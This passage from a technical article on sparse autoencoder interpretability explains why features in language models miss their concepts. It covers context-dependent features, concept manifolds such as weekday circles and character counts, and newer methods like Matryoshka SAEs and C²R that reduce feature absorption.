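| Look for the probe's direction in the reconstruction error | It is there, and no feature has a similar decoder direction | No feature for the concept |

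Telling hedging from a low L0 requires retraining the SAE. If the mixing fades when the SAE has more features, the SAE was too narrow and the mixing was hedging. If it fades when more features can be active on each input, the L0 was too low.

Two causes can also act together to silence a feature. In the earlier example of anti-correlation, the unrelated concept lowered the feature's sum from 0.97 to 0.73. If the weakest feature a TopK SAE keeps is at 0.8, the SAE drops the feature at 0.73, and either subtracting the unrelated concept or raising k would make it active again.

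## Does a feature respond to a concept only in certain contexts?

A feature can also detect its concept reliably in one kind of text and miss it in another. In August 2024 Anthropic reported that its SAEs contained clusters of closely related features that seemed to represent similar concepts but fired in different contexts. If one feature in a cluster responds to a concept only in news reports and another responds to it only in casual conversation, anyone who monitors just the news feature will miss the concept in casual conversation.

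### A word in a setting

The simplest cases are token-in-context features, which respond to one word or symbol, and only in a certain kind of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied the one-layer model in which Anthropic first described feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues later recalled that some of that model's features predicted biology nouns after the word "the" in text about biology.

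Anthropic's August 2024 notes mention several more:

- "Jordan" in text about Michael Jordan
- "sheet" in text about spreadsheets
- "of" in text about colours
- an opening bracket after ".bind" in computer code

Labels for such features can easily omit either the word or the setting. For the "sheet" feature, Anthropic inserted the decoder direction into Claude 3 Sonnet's activations in place of a word and had the model complete a sentence about what that word means. The completion described a thin, flat piece of material and didn't mention spreadsheets. For the "of" feature, an automatic labelling tool listed words like "shade" and "hue", which describe the setting but omit "of" itself. Someone who tested the "sheet" label on sheets of plywood, or the colour label on "a red car", could record misses even though both features were working as they had in training.

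The same word can refer to different concepts in different contexts. Templeton and colleagues found a separate group of features for legal and social immunity near an immunology feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. An immunology feature that doesn't respond to "diplomatic immunity" is not making an error, because the phrase refers to a different concept.

### Telling neighbouring features apart

Anthropic designed its sort test partly to check whether a reader can distinguish the meanings of features in a cluster. A language model judge reads the texts that most strongly activate each of two features, with the activating tokens and their strengths marked. It then reads one more text and predicts which feature is more likely to fire on it. Random guessing would be right half the time. The instructions warn the judge that the surrounding text may matter as much as the activating token.

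The difficulty of the judge's task depends on which two features are paired. Two features picked at random usually concern unrelated topics, so the judge can succeed with only a rough idea of each. Anthropic used random pairs, with Claude 3 Haiku as the judge, when it compared SAE designs, so we can learn little about clusters from that comparison.

If the judge does well on two neighbours, their examples show what separates them, and a more careful label could name the context. If it does badly, a label written from the same examples probably won't predict which texts each feature misses. Either way, the division could come from the model or the SAE. The test also can't find texts that activate neither neighbour, because it only uses texts that activate one of them.

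### Features that work across settings

Other features respond to a concept in very different settings. Templeton and colleagues showed translations of the Wikipedia sentence into several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on each one. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text.

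Researchers tested one feature in different contexts to work out what it responds to. It fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a Python program. It also fired on the same typo in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. But it stayed silent when "rihgt" appeared in English walking directions, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It also fired on code that divided by zero and on code that passed an invalid number to a function. The researchers labelled it "code error", and they suspect that many other features represent particular kinds of error.

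A feature can also depend on context because the concept it represents does. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to functions that add numbers. It fires on the name "bar" if the program defines bar as adding two numbers, even if bar only calls another function that does the adding. It correctly stays silent on the same name if bar multiplies the numbers.

These examples were selected, so they don't show how common such general features are. Templeton and colleagues also looked at features for basic Python syntax. Some fired on Java, which has similar syntax, but not on Haskell, which looks very different. The code-error feature was the only clear example they had found of a feature that fired across many programming languages.

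### Shared and language-specific features

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies a newer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with circuit tracing, which follows how features influence one another on the way to an answer. It also compares the features that fire on the same text in different languages. In its summary, Anthropic reports that English, French and Chinese share some features, and takes this as a sign that some of the model's concepts are universal.

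Whether a feature responds to a concept across languages may depend on its layer. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used transcoders, which are related to SAEs but predict the output of a model's layers instead of reconstructing their own input. In the middle layers, the model represented different languages in a shared space. In the final layers, a small set of frequently active features encoded the language of the text. Suppressing one language's features and activating another's could switch the language of the output.

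Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract features there. Their success with translations may therefore not extend to features from the first or last layers. The transcoder study linked poor performance in languages other than English to weak clusters in the middle layers and weak features in the late ones. If a concept is represented more weakly in one language, a feature with a fixed threshold will fail to respond to it more often there.

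### The texts that researchers inspect

Bricken and colleagues wrote that a feature's description should make sense on varied data, including artificial examples and examples unlike the training data. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that looking at only one collection of texts can mislead researchers.

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Bolukbasi and colleagues represented each sentence by a list of 768 numbers from the final layer and called each position in the list a neuron. They then looked at the sentences with the highest values for a neuron in four collections of text. For neuron 221, three of the collections suggested three different meanings:

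| Collection | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They asked about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages for answering questions | They described an event and began with its date |
| Novels | Someone took an object out of a pocket or bag |

The other neurons behaved similarly, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top examples or was drawn at random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent of the sets for random directions in activation space, and 14 per cent of the randomly drawn sets. A clear pattern in a direction's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents anything in the model.

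Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mostly to how sentences are arranged in activation space. Each collection occupies its own region, and a linear classifier could identify a sentence's collection with high accuracy. The sentences farthest along a direction therefore lie in a different region for each collection. Nearby sentences tend to have similar meanings, so each set of top sentences looks coherent. Annotators also varied a lot in how readily they saw patterns.

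Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers divided the sentences into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single collection, this happened for 23–30 per cent of neuron-word pairs, compared with about 1.7 per cent expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9 per cent of pairs. That is still far more than chance would produce in four collections at once, but most trends found in one collection did not hold in all the others.

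These results are about neurons and random directions, and SAE features may be more stable. Unlike neurons, which have some value on every sentence, SAE features are usually zero. Templeton and colleagues also found SAE features much easier to interpret than neurons.

Dorrell found a similar problem in an SAE, however. The GPT-2 feature for foreign words, which fires so widely on French text that some grammar features never fire without it, no longer picks out anything unusual there. Its label still fits, since nearly every word is foreign to English. English Wikipedia produced no nested pairs of this kind, but Python code did. The two features in one of these pairs behave very differently on ordinary web text:

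| Feature | On English web text | On Python code |
|---|---|---|
| Stray spaces | Fires on stray spaces in prose | Fires on the spaces that indent lines |
| Islands | Fires on islands and beaches, such as "Sapelo Island" | Fires inside nested indentation |

The island label doesn't describe the feature's behaviour on Python code at all. Someone who had inspected the feature only on Python would call it "nested indentation" and be just as surprised by its behaviour on a travel website.

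A second check, on the SAE's reconstruction error, gave a similar result. It picked out features that mostly responded to formatting on web pages, such as curly quotation marks and rows of equals signs. On code, 60–100 per cent of their activations were on whitespace.

These examples show features firing where their labels wouldn't predict it. The same dependence on training data can silence a feature. Suppose English text has a direction of its own that adds 0.4 to a feature's encoder sum, the feature's concept adds 0.6, and the threshold is 0.8:

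| Text | Encoder sum | Output |
|---|---|---|
| English, without the concept | 0.4 | Silent |
| English, with the concept | 1.0 | Fires |
| French, with the concept | 0.6 | Silent |

This feature always responds correctly on English text, so training an SAE only on English would produce no errors in this feature to correct. The feature does not respond to the concept in French, even though the concept is equally strong there.

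Position in the text can matter too. When Dorrell applied the same SAE to activations from layer 6, one feature appeared in 18 of the 22 nested pairs. At layer 8, the SAE's own layer, that feature fires on between 6 and 38 per cent of tokens in the first 40 positions of a passage and almost never after that. Snippets of about twenty tokens, like those Tian and colleagues used to measure sensitivity, lie entirely within the range where such a feature can fire, so their test would not detect that it goes silent in longer texts.

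### Is it the model, the autoencoder or the label?

A feature that detects a concept in news reports but not in conversations has three possible explanations. The model may represent the concept differently in the two settings. The model may represent it the same way in both, but the SAE splits it into a separate feature for each setting. Or the feature's label may be incomplete, naming the concept but not the setting. The label can also be incomplete in either of the first two cases, so it needs a separate test.

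To separate the model from the SAE, researchers can train a linear probe to detect the concept in one setting and test it in the other. Suppose u is the direction of the concept, p the direction of news and q the direction of conversation, all perpendicular and of length 1. If the model uses the same concept direction in both settings, its activations are

news with the concept: u + p

conversation with the concept: u + q

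An SAE can represent each of these with a single feature, pointing along u + p or u + q, which reduces the sparsity penalty just as a feature for "blue square" does. The SAE then has two features for the concept, and each may be inactive in the other's setting. Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because they share u.

Now train the probe only on news, with and without the concept. The activations are u + p and p, which differ by u, so u is the direction the probe learns. It reads 1 on conversations with the concept and 0 on those without, which means it works there too. If the model instead used a perpendicular direction w for the concept in conversations, the probe would read 0 in both cases and fail. The possible results are:

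| Probe trained on news, tested on conversations | Probe trained and tested on conversations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The model uses a shared direction, and the SAE causes the gap |
| Fails | Succeeds | The model uses a different direction in conversations |
| Fails | Fails | The concept is absent in conversations, or a linear probe can't find it |

A model may also represent a concept with partly overlapping directions in two settings. A probe trained in one setting would then do worse in the other, but still better than chance.

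A probe trained in one setting can fail in another even if the model uses the same direction for the concept in both, so a successful transfer is more informative than a failed one. For example, news reports about neuroscience may nearly always mention researchers and universities. A probe trained on them could learn to detect those words instead, and then fail on a conversation about neuroscience. Pairs of texts that differ only in the concept reduce this risk. The setting may also raise or lower all the probe's readings, which could make a fixed cut-off fail. It is safer to check whether texts with the concept get higher readings than similar texts without it.

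If the probe transfers, the next step is to see which features supply its direction in conversations. If a neighbouring feature does, that would confirm that the SAE has divided the concept by setting. If no feature does, the cause may be a threshold or another limit of the SAE.

To test the label, researchers can add the setting to it and have a judge use each version to predict the feature's activity on new texts that contain the concept, drawn from both settings. If the judge predicts the silences correctly with "neuroscience in news reports" but not with "neuroscience", the original label was incomplete. This test doesn't explain why the feature is limited to news; the probe is meant to do that.

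Different groups of texts about brain science activated different features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The same approach, training a probe on one group and testing it on another, could help show whether the model represents the groups differently or the SAE created the division.

### Holding the meaning fixed

Translations make it possible to change the language while keeping the meaning nearly the same. In September 2025 Anthropic returned to its work on translated text after noticing that translations of longer texts shared more features. It measured the overlap as intersection over union:

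overlap = (features active in both texts) / (features active in at least one)

If an English text and its French translation each activate 200 features and have 100 in common, the overlap is 100/300, or 0.33.

Anthropic considered two explanations. The overlap might come largely from activations unrelated to meaning, such as weak accidental ones or those of features for position in the text. Or the model might need some context before it fully represents the meaning, so that its features become more alike as the text goes on.

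To decide between them, the researchers compared the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, and then the last sentences. Sentences are about equally long throughout a paragraph, so this removes the effect of length. The last sentences usually shared more features than the first. With *unrelated* English and French sentences, the first sentences shared more. The overlap unrelated to meaning therefore seems to be greatest at the start, so features for position can't easily explain the result for translations.

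Anthropic concluded that the model probably has a richer understanding later in the text. If so, a feature may fire on an English sentence but not on its French translation because the model hasn't yet built the same representation in both languages. The feature could respond to both later in the paragraph.

Anthropic presented this as a preliminary result, and it is limited evidence about silent features. The model has processed the whole paragraph by the last sentence, so some of the shared features may represent earlier sentences. The overlap also combines all active features, so it can't show whether a particular concept was present when its feature stayed silent. Researchers could check for the concept directly by training a probe for it on English sentences and testing the probe on their French translations at the start and end of each paragraph.

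## Is the concept spread over several directions?

Some concepts may need more than one direction, even within one kind of text. Colours, dates and days of the week, for example, take many values, which a model may store along a curve or surface in activation space called a feature manifold. A feature that points at one part of the manifold will be silent on the rest, even if the SAE works perfectly.

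### Linear but not one-dimensional

In Anthropic's July 2024 notes, the researcher Chris Olah pointed out that the linear representation hypothesis combines two different claims. One is that each concept occupies a single direction. The other is that concepts behave linearly in the mathematical sense:

- **Addition:** if an input contains several concepts, the activation is the sum of their vectors.
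- **Scaling:** if a concept gets stronger, its vector gets longer but keeps its direction.

A concept can meet the conditions of addition and scaling without being one-dimensional. Suppose a model stores hue as an angle in a plane and vividness as distance from the centre. Each hue has its own ray, which behaves like a one-dimensional concept, so a linear probe for one hue would still work. Olah considers linearity more important than one-dimensionality, because most interpretability methods could adapt to concepts with several dimensions but not to a failure of addition or scaling.

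Any manifold could probably also be described as a set of one-dimensional concepts that occur together. Olah tentatively proposes continuity as the difference between the two. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for a manifold.

### A concept on a circle

Suppose a concept can take any value around a circle, such as the time on a 24-hour clock, and that its vector always has length 1. An SAE has six features for it, pointing at 0°, 60°, 120° and so on. Each fires when the cosine of the angle between its direction and the input exceeds 0.866, which means within 30° of its direction. An input at 40° gives:

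| Feature's direction | Cosine with the input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.77 | Silent |
| 60° | 0.94 | Fires |
| 120° | 0.17 | Silent |
| 180° | −0.77 | Silent |
| 240° | −0.94 | Silent |
| 300° | −0.17 | Silent |

The concept is present at full strength, but the feature at 0° is silent. If all positions are equally common, this feature has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of one sixth as a detector of the whole concept.

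Unlike absorption, this case has no general feature, and each of the six features covers only part of the circle. A single direction in this plane couldn't cover the whole circle either, because the activation's projection onto it would be positive on one half and negative on the other. The length of the activation's projection onto the plane is 1 at every angle, so it indicates the concept everywhere on the circle, but no single SAE feature computes that length.

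Four features, 90° apart, would be enough to rebuild every point on the circle. An SAE uses more because this lowers the sparsity penalty. If neighbouring features are φ radians apart, and the two nearest features rebuild each input exactly, the average L1 penalty is 2 tan(φ/2) / φ:

| Features on the circle | Average L1 penalty |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 6 | 1.10 |
| 8 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 1.01 |

The saving shrinks quickly, because the penalty can't fall below 1 without making the reconstruction too short. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) saw the same pattern when they trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. In what they call tiling, extra features kept lowering the loss slightly, and it could take dozens of them before the loss levelled off.

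All of those points were equally far from the centre. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, as it would for a concept of varying strength, the loss levelled off at about two features per dimension, or about four for a circle.

The six-feature example suggests why. A feature needs a cut-off to respond to only a narrow stretch of the circle, but with a fixed cut-off, the width of that stretch changes with the input's strength. At strength 0.5, no encoder product can reach the cut-off of 0.866, so all six features are silent. At strength 2, an input at 40° gives 1.53 for the feature at 0° and 1.88 for the one at 60°, so both fire. Four features with no cut-off avoid this problem because each responds to the same half of the circle at any strength, though each is still silent on the other half.

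### Days of the week

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used SAEs to search for manifolds in real models. They reasoned that features covering the same manifold should have similar decoder directions, so they sorted the features of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity. Then they rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time and looked at their shape. In three clusters, which represented the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, the points lay in order around a circle. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

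A concept that spans two dimensions in the data may still be made of simpler parts. Engels and colleagues call a concept reducible if its parts vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or never occur together, as breeds of dog might. They scored every cluster for both properties. The days ranked 9th out of 1,000, the years 15th and the months 28th, although a different way of combining the scores put the months 105th. They could interpret few of the other high-scoring clusters and don't know whether irreducible multi-dimensional concepts are rare or their method misses them.

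To find out whether models use these circles, researchers gave several models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, got 29 weekday questions and 143 month questions right. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, even though it has the circles.

For Mistral and Llama, they then edited the activation at the token for the starting day or month:

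1. Fit a circle to that token's activations across all the prompts.
2. Move the activation to the point on the circle for a different day.
3. Set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts.

In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the token's whole activation, so the circle carries nearly all the information about the starting day that the model uses for this task. When the researchers moved the activation to other points in the plane, including points off the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

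The plane from the SAE cluster also worked. The researchers measured the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a more negative number means a better edit. In layer 8 of Mistral, the SAE's plane gave −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the activations. When they used the same two circles in layer 6, the SAE's still gave −2.32, but the fitted one gave 0.03. So a group of SAE features can capture a manifold well even though each feature covers only part of it.

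### Counting characters in a line

There are only seven days, so a label such as "Monday" can describe the part of the circle a feature covers. On a finer scale, these parts are harder to recognise. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives tokens rather than individual characters.

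In a crosscoder with 10 million features, ten features tracked the character count, each over its own range. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that works across several layers. One feature, for instance, fired at about 35–55 characters and another at about 45–65. The ranges widened as the count grew, and two features were active for most counts.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variance. The summed contributions of just the ten features closely reproduced the curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

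Two interventions show that the model uses this part of the activation. Removing the subspace that contains the curve raised loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. Within the six dimensions, replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

The model stores the count along a curve, yet a linear probe predicted it almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985. A curve can rise steadily along one direction while it bends through others, so the probe's accuracy does not show that the count lies on a straight line. Storing 150 counts on a straight line would require either very large activations or very small gaps between neighbouring counts, while giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions.

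The model also uses the extra dimensions to compare quantities. Some attention heads, which move information between tokens, rotate the curve for the current count to line up with a similar curve for the line's width. The curves match best when the count is slightly below the width, which signals that the end of the line is near. This rotation would be impossible if each quantity lay along a single direction.

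A feature that responds to character counts of 35–55 is correctly silent at 80, but a researcher might not recognise that it covers only that range. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks. Reading the texts that activated them didn't make the differences clear, but plotting the features' activity against the character count did. If each feature were labelled "text with line breaks", it would appear to miss most of the inputs that fit the label.

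Some of the gaps also seem to have other causes. Three features covered roughly the same range, starting at about 20 characters, but one responded more strongly on long lines and another near the end of a line. Separate features responded to short, medium and long tokens, but some common tokens activated none of them. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that features for those particular tokens had partly absorbed the length information.

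### Can a manifold use up the features?

Tiling can also silence features for unrelated concepts, because an SAE can't use a feature elsewhere once it has added it to a manifold. Michaud and colleagues modelled how an SAE divides N features among concepts. They assumed that the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss from a manifold with n features is proportional to n^−β. If β is small, adding features to a manifold keeps reducing the loss noticeably even when it already has many.

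If β is larger than α, the number of concepts with at least one feature grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, an SAE ten times as wide finds only about five times as many concepts. In a simulation where only the most common concept was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million features found 3 million concepts, which would leave all other concepts without a feature of their own.

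It is still unclear whether this happens in practice. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, but tiling mostly stopped when they let the strength vary, which they consider more realistic. Their estimate of α is also doubtful. They put it at 0.5 to 0.7 because firing frequencies in two Gemma Scope SAEs fell as rank to the power of −0.57 and −0.74. But the exponent in their own formula is −(1 + α), so these values would make α negative and rule the problem out.

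If hundreds of features divide up a manifold, many of their decoder directions should be nearly parallel. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, at most about 100 features had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues found that in one SAE, all of these neighbours had stopped firing altogether, so they weren't dividing up a manifold.

The character count is also evidence against runaway tiling, in which larger dictionaries keep cutting a curve into shorter stretches. Gurnee and colleagues compared three dictionaries of different sizes and found features with very similar ranges in each, though the larger dictionaries did split some features by line width.

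### Putting the pieces back together

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of features is active at every point, and their values show the position.
- **Shattering:** different features take over on different stretches, as in the six-feature example.
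- **Dilution:** many overlapping features are active, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

They trained SAEs of five designs on Llama 3.1 8B, including TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. For each known manifold, they picked the most useful features one at a time and measured how well the group reconstructed it. Accuracy kept rising well after the group had more features than the manifold has dimensions. This points to dilution, because under capture a group of about that size would be enough. On the manifold for years, most SAEs had some features for the last digit, which fired on one year in every ten, and others for the decade. Someone who expects either kind to fire on every year will find it silent on most of them.

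Dilution makes the groups hard to find. Decoder similarity led Engels's team to the weekday circle, but Bhalla and colleagues argue that features of one manifold can point in very different directions. In the circle example, the features at 0° and 180° have a cosine similarity of −1. They therefore looked at which features fire together, using the Ising model from physics. Let sᵢ be 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is silent. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

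exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

where the first sum runs over pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between features i and j. It is positive if they tend to fire together and negative if one tends to be silent when the other fires. Features that divide up a manifold should have strongly negative links, so the method groups features with strong links of either sign.

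This regrouping recovered groups of features for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. It also recovered a group nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. The direct comparison with decoder similarity used only three features from each of three manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping a workaround and warn that it is unreliable, because many features respond to more than one thing.

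They also suggest that manifolds could explain why SAEs trained from different random initializations learn different features. On a full circle, six features starting at 0° work as well as six starting at 30°, so a feature may respond at 20° in one SAE and be silent there in another. The character count has a natural starting point at zero, and Gurnee and colleagues think this may be why their dictionaries agreed.

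### A ring or seven separate days?

The days of the week, the standard example of a manifold, may not form a continuous one. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, much as Olah's test requires. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, saw the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt that they encode time. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

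They also tested whether the position between days affects the model's predictions. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation the same distance in a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

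The gaps between the days also remained in ordinary web text. Gupta and colleagues swapped the other six days into each excerpt and found that the preceding text mostly shifted the activations for all seven days together. This shared shift had made each day's activations look widely scattered, and subtracting it left seven separate clusters.

In sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the model's activations stayed in line with one of the days rather than falling between the two. They moved 21–27 per cent closer to the centre when the two days were equally likely. If an SAE feature for Monday weakened in the same way, its activation on an uncertain mention could fall below the cut-off. The study didn't test this, because its main experiments used no SAEs.

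This is consistent with the finding that the circle is two-dimensional, because Engels's definition doesn't require continuity. Seven separate points in a plane can also form a concept that doesn't break down into simpler parts. But it affects how to interpret a feature's silence. If the model has seven distinct states, a Monday feature should stay silent on Tuesday, and "days of the week" is the wrong label for it. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are especially likely to look discrete, and they left concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, for later work.

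### One direction cut up, or a manifold?

A group of related features that fire on different inputs doesn't have to come from a manifold. The model may store the concept along a single direction that the SAE has divided, as with a feature for "blue circle" and another for "blue square". Several tests could distinguish these cases:

| Test | One direction that the SAE divided | A manifold |
|---|---|---|
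| Train a probe on some of the inputs and test it on the rest | It works on all of them | It may fail on distant parts of the curve |
| Compare the features' decoder directions | All pairs share one component | Similarity depends on position along the curve |
| Remove one direction from the activation | The model loses the concept | The model keeps much of it until the whole subspace is gone |
| Use inputs with intermediate values | No ordered path is necessary | Activations lie between the neighbours, and the output changes to match |

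In the decoder test, every pair of features has a cosine similarity of 0.5 if they share a direction in the same way as the news and conversation features did. If the six features are instead evenly spaced on a circle, pairs have similarities of 0.5, −0.5 or −1, depending on how far apart they are.

Real manifolds can make both this test and the one with a probe harder to interpret. In the circles that Engels and colleagues found, the direction of greatest variation usually corresponded to the concept's intensity, so the shape was closer to a cone. All points on a cone share the direction of its axis, so a probe along that axis could detect "some day of the week" for every day, even though the particular day depends on the angle around the axis. Researchers should therefore subtract the shared direction before they look for a curve.

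So far, first letters fit the single-direction reading well, based on the letter probes and the ablations on "short". The character count is the strongest evidence for a manifold, because ordinary text contains all the intermediate values and changing the position on the curve changes where the model breaks the line.

Neither reading has comparable support for a broad topic such as brain science, whose texts activate several different groups of features. Researchers can raise a character count one step at a time, but a topic has no obvious scale to vary. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this approach is demanding even for known quantities and hard to do correctly for more complex concepts.

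## Do newer training methods close the gaps?

A Monday feature should stay silent on Tuesday, and no training method should change that. Absorption, however, comes from the way SAEs are trained, and most of the new methods since 2025 try to remove it by changing the loss or the encoder. On first-letter tests, several of these methods more than halve absorption. There is much less evidence that features in these SAEs miss fewer inputs overall.

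### Nested autoencoders

The best-known remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the features in a fixed order and train several nested SAEs at once. Their main SAEs have five levels, which contain the first 2,048 features, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all 65,536. Each level must reconstruct the activation using only its own features:

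loss = ‖a − â₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖a − â₆₁₄₄‖² + … + ‖a − â₆₅₅₃₆‖²

(The full loss has a small extra term that keeps features from falling silent for good.)

To see why this protects a parent, take perpendicular directions u for the parent and v for the child, and suppose that the inner level contains the parent's feature but not the child's. On an input with both, the activation is u + v:

| | Error of the inner level | Error of the full SAE | L1 penalty of the full SAE |
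|---|---|---|---|
| Both features intact | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Absorption | 2 | 0 | 1.41 |

An ordinary SAE has no inner level, so absorption reduces its penalty without increasing its error. In a Matryoshka SAE, the inner level can't use the child's feature. If the parent's feature goes silent, nothing in that level reconstructs u, and the error rises by 1. Ignoring shrinkage, the saving of 0.59 outweighs this increase only if the penalty's weight λ is above about 1.7. The threshold falls to about 0.63 if the inner level has an L1 penalty too. The main SAEs use BatchTopK instead of a penalty. Absorption then frees a place for another feature, but it still increases the inner level's error.

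The protection works only between levels. If every level contains either both the parent and the child or neither, training encourages absorption as much as before. This applies to any such pair among the 34,816 features found only in the outermost level, which are more than half of the total. In a toy model, Bussmann and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the level sizes at random during training, so that any two features were sometimes in different levels. On Gemma 2 2B, however, fixed sizes did slightly better than random ones.

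The toy model had 20 true features arranged in a tree. An ordinary SAE's parent features went silent when their children fired, while the Matryoshka SAE's kept firing. A similar contrast appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the matching feature was silent on "Lily", and a feature for that name fired instead. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features also had a Lily feature, but its general feature for female words still fired on "Lily".

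On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 features and an L0 of 40, the differences were large:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption score | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAEs took about 50 per cent longer to train and reconstructed activations slightly less accurately. At higher L0, however, the model predicted text about as well from their reconstructions as from those of other designs.

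### Penalising similar directions

Absorption makes the decoder directions of parent and child more alike. In the toy model with one parent and one child, their cosine similarity is 0.71 instead of 0. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) therefore penalizes high cosine similarity between features.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, also take into account how active the features are. For each feature i, they find the feature j with the most similar decoder direction, and add up

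ρ² × (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

Here ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if that is negative. Zᵢ is the list of feature i's values on all inputs in a training batch, and ‖Zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

This length distinguishes a split concept from an intact one. Suppose a concept appears at strength 1 in four inputs. If one feature fires on all four, its list has length √4 = 2. If two features fire on two inputs each, the lengths add up to √2 + √2 ≈ 2.83. The L1 penalty is 4 in both cases.

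For absorption, take 100 inputs from the earlier toy model, of which 20 contain only the parent and five contain both parent and child:

| | L1 penalty | Sum of lengths | ρ² | C²R term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features intact | 30 | 7.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Absorption | 27.1 | 7.63 | 0.5 | 3.8 |

Absorption lowers the L1 penalty and raises the C²R term. But nearly all of that increase comes from ρ², because the sum of lengths rises by only 5 per cent. So in this example, C²R mostly penalizes similar directions, with more weight on active features. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it also has this effect.

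They also prove that the sum of lengths rises with absorption only when the child's feature carries more than a certain share of the parent's direction, which is a third in the toy model. Below that share, more absorption lowers the sum, and only ρ² counteracts absorption. Of the 4,555 absorbed pairs they checked in their trained SAEs, 88.1 per cent were above the required share.

Their comparison of methods is useful because it trains every design on the same data, again with 65,536 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B but with an L0 of 100. These are averages over five training runs:

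| Method | Absorption | Output score | Similarity to nearest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.9621 | 0.333 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.9615 | 0.104 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.9628 | 0.099 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.9597 | 0.187 |

The output score is 1 if replacing the activation with its reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if it worsens them as much as replacing the activation with zeros.

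Jin and colleagues write that C²R has the lowest absorption in this test, but in their own figures Matryoshka SAEs have about half as much absorption. Elsewhere they rank C²R first by leaving out Matryoshka SAEs, because those reconstruct activations less well. That loss is small, at 0.0024 on the output score, and many users would accept it. The difference between C²R and OrtSAE is smaller than the variation between training runs. Jin and colleagues also report that C²R had the lowest absorption in tests on two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B.

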